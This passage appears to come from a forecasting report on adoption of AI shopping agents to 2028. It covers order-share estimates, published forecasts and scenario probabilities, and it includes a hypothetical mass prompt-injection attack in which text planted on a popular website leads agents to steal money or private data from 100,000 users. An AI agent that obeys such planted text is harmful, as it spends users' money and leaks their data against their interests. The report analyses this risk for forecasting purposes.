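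Agents place far fewer orders than these figures might suggest, and estimates of their share differ widely. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016 per cent. *美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives 0.4 per cent of orders, about 25 times as many, and 0.2 per cent of spending.

Huxiu's two percentages also don't fit Forter's order sizes. Huxiu reports that agents place 0.4 per cent of orders and account for 0.2 per cent of spending. But if their average order is more than twice the usual size, as Forter reports, they should account for about 0.9 per cent of spending. The figures probably come from different groups of shops. A forecast therefore has to start from a range, with agents placing between one in 6,150 and one in 250 orders.

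Agent orders have grown extremely fast. Forter counted 16 times as many at the end of November as in the first week of September, and 197 times as many in Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. These multiples are unstable because the starting numbers were tiny. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Forter's multiple for Cyber Week as 115.

This growth rate cannot last long. If agents' share of orders started at 0.4 per cent and grew 16-fold every 90 days, it would reach 6.4 per cent after three months and exceed 100 per cent after six. Much of the increase came from one new product, Meta's Muse, which placed 53 per cent of agent orders in the last week of November. The holidays and Forter's growing ability to recognise agents may also have contributed.

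Muse, Grok and some smaller agents place orders by operating a shop's own website. Such orders rose from 15 per cent of Forter's agent orders in early September to 80 per cent in late November, so most agent shopping is now agentic browsing. Forter's figures do not separate purchases the user approved from those the agent made alone.

### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts of AI shopping differ mainly because they count different things. *Your Next Buyer Could Be An Agent. Stock Two Shelves* (Hex-ko, 2026) cites one forecast that agents will carry out 8.8 per cent of e-commerce transactions by 2029 and another that up to 50 per cent will involve agents or answer engines. If a shopper asks a chatbot about running shoes and then buys them from a shop's website, the purchase counts in the second forecast but not the first.

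| Forecast | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, for Cyber Week 2026 | "AI-driven" sales | $75.8 billion |
| EMARKETER, for 2026 | AI-driven US online sales | Under $50 billion, about 3% of the total |
| EMARKETER, for 2030 | The same | Nearly $300 billion, 15% of the total |
| Juniper Research, for 2030 | Payments through agents worldwide, including between businesses | $1.5 trillion |

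The first of these forecasts comes from the Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026), and the next two come from EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026). Salesforce expected more AI-driven sales in one week than EMARKETER expected in the US in a year. The forecasts may cover different areas, but Salesforce's looser definition of AI-driven sales probably explains much of the gap. The Juniper figure comes from Pérez's *El comercio agéntico podría mover 1,5 billones de dólares en 2030* (2026). Juniper also expects 1.3 billion people to use agentic commerce by 2031, according to MediaPost's *Agentic Commerce Forecast To Reach 1.3B Users By 2031* (2026).

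The forecast of 8.8 per cent by 2029 is the easiest to compare with actual orders. To reach it from Huxiu's starting point, agent orders would have to grow 22-fold, nearly tripling every year. From Manic's, they would have to grow about 540-fold, or eightfold every year. Either rate is possible for a product this new, but neither seems a safe central estimate.

The record of AI forecasts is a reason not to be too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

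Todd's examples suggest that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities more than its use. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters expected AI to help with 4 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, and it helped with 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

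Forecasters also slightly underestimated how well AI would be able to operate a computer. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

In the one clear test of a forecast about browsing agents, OpenAI overestimated demand for ChatGPT Agent. That mistake is weaker evidence about agents in 2028, which will be much more capable, but better software doesn't by itself give people more errands to delegate. The forecasting record therefore supports raising an estimate of adoption somewhat, but by less than Todd's mathematics example might suggest.

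### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are this report's estimates for American adults, assuming that prompt injection still has no complete fix. A range such as 30–50 per cent means that any probability within it is reasonable given the present evidence.

A mass hijack here means a single attack that takes money or private data through at least 100,000 people's agents before the end of 2028. "Refunds promised" means that a card network or a leading provider guarantees refunds for hijacked purchases by the end of 2027.

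| Monthly use by the end of 2028 | No mass hijack, liability unsettled | No mass hijack, refunds promised | One mass hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of adults have an AI read web pages for them | 85–95% | 85–95% | 80–90% |
| At least 20% have an agent act in an account where they are logged in | 50–70% | 55–75% | 30–50% |
| At least 10% buy through an agent and approve each purchase | 30–50% | 40–60% | 10–25% |
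| At least 3% let an agent buy without approving each purchase | 20–35% | 30–50% | 5–15% |

If we guess that a mass hijack has a 20 per cent chance and the other two cases 40 per cent each, the midpoints give overall probabilities of about 90, 60, 40 and 30 per cent.

Widespread adoption is most likely for agents that read web pages, because about half of online shoppers already consult AI and hijacking an agent during reading usually does little harm. For agents that act in users' accounts, the threshold is about 54 million adults. Faisal reported that Muse passed 20 million downloads within about ten weeks of its launch, and Google could add many more users by offering Chrome's agent to nonpaying users. However, downloads don't measure monthly use, and many people try an agent only once.

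Order data offer a check on the threshold for approved purchases, about 27 million adults. EMARKETER's figures imply that Americans will spend about $1.6 trillion online in 2026, or roughly 1.4 billion orders a month at $98 an order. If each of the 27 million people bought once a month through an agent, agents would place about 2 per cent of orders. Reaching that level in two years would take 5-fold growth from Huxiu's starting point or about 120-fold growth from Manic's.

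If order sizes stay as they are now, 2 per cent of orders would be a little over 4 per cent of spending. If AI-driven sales grow steadily between EMARKETER's figures for 2026 and 2030, they would reach about 7 per cent in 2028, though EMARKETER uses a broader definition. A 40 per cent chance of reaching the threshold is therefore somewhat more cautious than EMARKETER's forecast, and much more cautious than the forecast of 8.8 per cent by 2029.

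How many people let agents buy things without approval depends largely on what companies allow. ChatGPT Wallet requires approval for every purchase, though OpenAI expects to relax this eventually. If two or three large providers let users set a monthly budget for an agent to spend on groceries, 3 per cent of adults could soon be buying this way. If providers keep requiring approval for each purchase, hardly anyone will be able to, however willing they are.

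Promised refunds raise the chance of reaching either purchasing threshold by about ten percentage points, and the chances of reaching the other thresholds by less. The history of payment technology doesn't justify a much larger increase, since cards and cash machines spread before customers had strong protection. Refunds also wouldn't help people who mainly worry about their emails leaking.

The difference between two columns reflects more than the effect of the promise. A provider is more likely to guarantee refunds if it already knows that hijacks are rare and that customers are coming back, and both would favour adoption even without the guarantee. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that it remains open whether they can handle conditional ones. Putting these twelve questions to several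 of them would still be an easy check.

### If one attack hijacks many agents

Suppose that in autumn 2027 someone plants text on a popular website and uses it to steal $500 from each of 100,000 people through their AI agents. The direct loss would be $50 million, which a large AI company could refund within days. The effect on adoption would depend mostly on how users, companies and banks responded.

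In the Bass example, adoption stands at 22 per cent in the fifth year, with 5 per cent of users quitting each year. If a scare made half of the users leave at once but changed nothing else, adoption would return to 22 per cent in about 21 months. If the yearly share who quit also rose permanently to 30 per cent, the recovery would take about five years, and adoption would later level off near 34 per cent instead of 88.

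The history of payment fraud suggests that the quicker recovery is more likely when victims get their money back. PayPal kept growing through its worst months of fraud, and more than nine in ten bank customers who received a refund stayed with their bank for at least six months. But those customers mostly suffered separate thefts that nobody else heard about. A mass hijack of agents would be in the news and would frighten people who had lost nothing.

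Companies could also react faster than users. A provider might disable unapproved purchases on the day of the attack, and banks might decline agents' payments until they understood the attack. The estimate for unsupervised buying therefore falls proportionally the most after the mass hijack, from 20–35 to 5–15 per cent. The estimate for reading pages barely changes, because someone using an agent to compare hotels has little reason to stop.

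An attack that copied private messages could do more lasting damage than one that took money, because more of the victims would probably never return. The date of an attack also matters, because adoption would have almost two years to recover before the forecast ends if the attack came in early 2027, but almost no time if it came in autumn 2028.

### What would change these estimates

Several observations before the end of 2027 should move the forecast by more than the width of a typical news story's optimism or gloom.

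| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Agents place over 1% of American online orders in Cyber Week 2027 | Raise approved buying to 60–75% |
| Agents place under 0.1% | Lower approved buying to 10–20% |
| Most people who buy through an agent still do so six months later | Raise both kinds of buying by about 10 points |
| Two leading providers let users set a budget and stop approving purchases | Raise buying without approval to 45–60% |
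| A card network makes users bear the cost of hijacked purchases | Lower buying without approval by about 10 points |
| A provider reports hijack losses above 50 cents per $100 spent | Lower both kinds of buying by 10–15 points |

Current estimates of the share of orders differ by a factor of 25, so the share is useful only if someone counts it the same way in both years. Repeat use may be more informative because it measures d directly, while downloads and first purchases measure only how many people are curious. Providers have these figures but rarely publish them.

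A rule from the card networks would be easier to observe. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) forecasts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for agents' purchases. State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own earlier predictions, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. On that record, the rule has roughly an even chance of arriving in time. What the rule says matters more than whether it arrives, because a rule that made users pay for hijacked agents' purchases would settle liability but still discourage people from using agents.

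Adoption also depends on which shops let agents in. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reports that Walmart now lets customers use Muse to find its deals, while Amazon still doesn't let outside agents buy on its site. If Amazon opened its checkout, the forecasts for both kinds of buying should rise by 5 to 10 points, even if agents were just as easy to hijack.
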